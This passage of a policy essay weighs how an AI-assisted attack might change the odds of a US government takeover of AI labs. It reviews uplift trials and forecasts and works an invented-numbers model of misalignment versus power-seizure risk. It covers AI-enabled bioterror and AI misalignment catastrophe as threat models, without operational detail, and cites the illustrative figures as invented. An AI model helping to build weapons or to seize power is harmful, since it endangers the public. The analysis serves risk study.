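However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But participants had a fully equipped lab and never had to join the steps into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles they did not. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist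 might get much more out of the same models.

An attacker also has to want to use such a weapon. The Washington think tank CSIS's brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that most terrorists are conservative about technology because a failed experiment can expose or destroy their group. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most groups also have supporters they do not want to infect. CSIS therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. For example, Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in the November 2025 Delhi bombing used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to build an explosive device.

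CSIS is more worried about cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake than about ordinary terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members and sought biological weapons. People like this are rare, but if one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, the caution of ordinary terrorists is only limited reassurance.

Hacking requires no laboratory, and AI's hacking abilities are easier to see, as with Anthropic's Mythos. But killing thousands of people is harder with software than with a pathogen, and CSIS thinks states generally prefer deniable operations that avoid a direct fight with a stronger country.

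Forecasters consider a large biological attack unlikely, but the risk is not negligible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If those rates held for five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 1.5%, or about 7% if AI had those abilities.

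It is unclear which of these figures fits better now. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on troubleshooting tests, which favors the higher one. But their own trial suggests that high test scores do not translate into much practical help for novices. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the trial's results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would only double, presumably because laboratory skill is only one obstacle. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that substantial help from AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%.

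Some surveys sound much more alarming. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a survey of 272 experts, published in June 2026. The panel thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the survey's definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so a wave of fraud that killed nobody could count.

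None of these forecasts covers an AI-assisted attack that kills a few thousand people. Such an attack is probably more likely than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, since it requires much less from the attackers. Any probability from 2% to 20% for such an attack by the end of 2030 seems defensible.

### Forecasts of a takeover

Several websites have asked people to bet on a government takeover or estimate its probability. Traders on Kalshi, a real-money market, bet on whether the US government will have "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). Octagon AI gives a later price for that market. Metaculus has a similar question with a deadline of 2029, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), and an older one about whether the group that develops the first AGI will belong to a nationalized organization,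 *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. Manifold, a play-money market, has a question about one company, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, and a broader set, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*.

| What would have to happen | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi) | March 2026 | 37% |
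| The same | June 2026 | 40% |
| Control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 20% |
| The same | June 2026 | 23% |
| Functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | April 2026 | 14% |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 2030 (Manifold) | September 2025 | 47% |
| A nationalized organization develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 12% |

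These numbers are only modestly reliable. The Kalshi price in June was based on just 419 traded contracts, and very few people had bet on the Manifold questions. The wording also matters a great deal. A government takeover of one small AI company would settle the Kalshi question but tell us little about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Manifold's question about Anthropic counts the power to override the company's leaders on deploying models as control, and on a loose reading, the export directive of June 2026 briefly came close to giving the government that power.

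A more careful forecast came from a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked them to assume that, by the end of 2035, an American developer builds the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The participants then estimated the chance that the system "is built and acquired via a [US government]-led project". This counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped and received the finished model.

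The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The group divided the 34% among five kinds of project: a government-led consortium (14%), a single contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), a company nationalized partway through the work (4%) and a company that the government compels to do the work (3%). The consortium is closest to a single project, but two labs working together would count as one even if others kept training frontier models outside it. So 14% probably overestimates the chance of a single project, at least on the workshop's assumptions.

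None of these forecasts gives the probability of a takeover after an attack. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that one workshop participant thought a sudden disaster could motivate nationalization, but they also record the objection that officials would probably know what the labs were doing and would not be surprised. The closest thing to a conditional forecast comes from a 2023 workshop on AI policy held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Participants thought there was a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used in training by 2025, but a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. This is weak evidence about what would follow a mass-casualty attack, because typically only five or six people answered each question, and a disaster could also count as a moderate catastrophe if it led a senior official of a major power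 to express concern in public. It does suggest that an attack could multiply the chance of a drastic policy and still leave it below 50%.

The government might also take over the AI labs without an attack, and the more likely that is, the less an attack can add to the chance of a takeover. Alex Karp of Palantir said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs (Fortune, 2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them.

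### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are all invented, and nobody should quote them as forecasts. They show how the pieces fit together.

Suppose that a single American project has a 5% chance of coming about if there is no attack. After an attack, the government has a 30% chance of taking over the labs, and a takeover has a 50% chance of leading to a merger. The chance of a single project after an attack is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Suppose also that the two dangers depend on the number of projects like this:

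| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI | 10% | 8% |
| Seizure of power | 3% | 8% |

The merged project has a slightly lower risk of misalignment because it has no domestic competitors, but a considerably higher political risk because fewer people can refuse to cooperate with whoever runs it.

Without an attack, the overall risks are

misalignment: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 8% = 9.9%

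seizure of power: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 8% = 3.25%

After an attack, they are

misalignment: 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 8% = 9.7%

seizure of power: 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 8% = 3.75%

Without an attack, misalignment is about 3.0 times as likely as a seizure of power, and after an attack it is about 2.6 times as likely. If a merger were certain, both risks would be 8%.

A single project could change the mix of risks greatly, but the attack changes the forecast very little. It triples the chance of a single project, yet the labs still remain separate in 85% of cases. After an attack, people should worry a little more about a seizure of power, though on these numbers they would still have more reason to worry about misalignment. They should revise their views much more if Congress merges the labs.

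The effect is smaller still before anyone knows whether there will be an attack. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the overall chance of a single project is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6%. The possibility of an attack adds one percentage point to the chance of a single project and 0.05 percentage points to the risk of a seizure of power.

The result depends heavily on what happens after the attack:

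| Chance of takeover | Chance that a takeover leads to a merger | Chance of a single project | Misalignment | Seizure of power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.9% | 3.25% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 9.7% | 3.75% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 9.1% | 5.25% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 8.4% | 7.05% | 1.2 |

If an attack leaves the chance of a single project at 5%, the weight of each risk stays the same. The two risks come close in weight only if a government takeover and a merger are both very likely, and how governments have acted after past attacks gives little reason to expect that.

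The risks also depend on the project's design and purpose. If Congress designed the project badly in the weeks after a massacre, its risk of a seizure of power might be 12% instead of 8%, which would make the overall risk after an attack 4.35%. If the project's purpose were to beat China, it might take more chances than separate labs would, with a 12% risk of a misalignment catastrophe instead of 8%. A merger would then increase the risks of both a misalignment catastrophe and a seizure of power.

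### When would a merger lower the total risk?

If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. In the example, the total is 10% + 3% = 13% with several projects and 8% + 8% = 16% with one, so the merger does more harm than good.

The merger adds five percentage points to the risk of a seizure of power, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from misalignment by more than five points. That means more than halving misalignment risk, from 10% to below 5%. This break-even point does not depend on how likely an attack is, because it compares a world with a merger to a world without one.

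Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely can agree with all of this reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. In the example, the merger cuts the misalignment risk by a fifth. If that risk starts at 50%, it falls to 40%, and the total falls from 53% to 48%, even though the rest of the risk rises by five percentage points. The merger breaks even if misalignment risk starts at 25%, because a fifth of 25% is five points, which offsets that rise.

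The assumption that the outcomes are equally bad is also disputable. Many people would rather live under a dictatorship than have everyone die, since a dictatorship might end. In the example, the merger removes two points of misalignment risk and adds five points of risk from a seizure of power, so it reduces expected harm if a seizure would be less than 40% as bad as a misalignment catastrophe. But a ruler with obedient AI workers might be much harder to remove than past dictators, which is a reason to give a seizure more weight.

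The outcomes can also overlap. People who seized power with the help of AI might then lose control of it, and adding the two risks would count that disaster twice.

### How much weight does misuse deserve?

An attack that uses AI might change who controls AI afterwards. People who compare AI risks often leave this out and judge misuse by the number of people an attack might kill. An attack that killed 3,000 people would be terrible, but on that measure it is tiny compared with a catastrophe that killed everyone.

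In the original example, an attack raises the combined risk of the two larger disasters by 0.3 percentage points, from 13.15% to 13.45%. If either disaster were as bad as the death of all eight billion people, that increase would be as bad as 24 million expected deaths, or 8,000 times the number killed in the attack itself. This estimate is only as reliable as the invented numbers it uses, but even if the true increase were a hundred times smaller, the indirect harm would be much larger than the direct harm.

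But the indirect effect could also be a benefit. For the person who starts with a 50% risk from misalignment, the same attack lowers the combined risk from 52.75% to 52.25%, because it makes a merger more likely and she thinks a merger is safer. This is no reason to welcome an attack, since the deaths would be certain and the benefit depends on a guess about how a hypothetical project would behave. She can also argue for a merger in Congress without an attack, and a project that Congress designed calmly would probably be safer than one it designed in a panic.

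A merger is also only one of the ways in which an attack could change the larger risks. Strict licensing is a more likely response and might matter as much. Suppose that after an attack there is a 15% chance of a single project and a 40% chance that the labs stay separate but need licenses, which cut the risk from misalignment to 9% and raise the risk of a seizure of power to 3.5%. In the remaining 45% of cases, nothing changes. The overall risks are then

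misalignment: 0.15 × 8% + 0.40 × 9% + 0.45 × 10% = 9.3%

seizure of power: 0.15 × 8% + 0.40 × 3.5% + 0.45 × 3% = 3.95%

The total is 13.25%, only 0.1 percentage points higher than without an attack. Licensing offsets most of the harm from the extra chance of a merger, and slightly better licensing would turn the indirect effect into a small benefit.

Other responses could raise or lower the total risk. An attack might frighten Washington and Beijing into slowing down together, or persuade each of them that it needs stronger AI for defense. It might also lead to mass surveillance while the labs stay in private hands. CSIS ranks abuse of AI by governments fighting terrorism among the most serious long-term dangers, since systems built to find terrorists could come to be used for political monitoring. A government with such a system would be better placed to seize power, even if it never merged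 the labs.

So misuse deserves more weight than its direct deaths suggest, but it is hard to say which course of action that extra weight supports. Someone who mainly fears a seizure of power has one more reason to prevent attacks, though doing so may not be the most effective way to reduce that danger. If an attack has a 10% chance, preventing it for certain would lower the risk of a seizure of power by 0.05 points in the original example. Safeguards that cut a single project's risk of a seizure from 8% to 6% would lower the overall risk by 0.12 points. This is more than twice as much because the safeguards would also help if fear of China had caused the merger.
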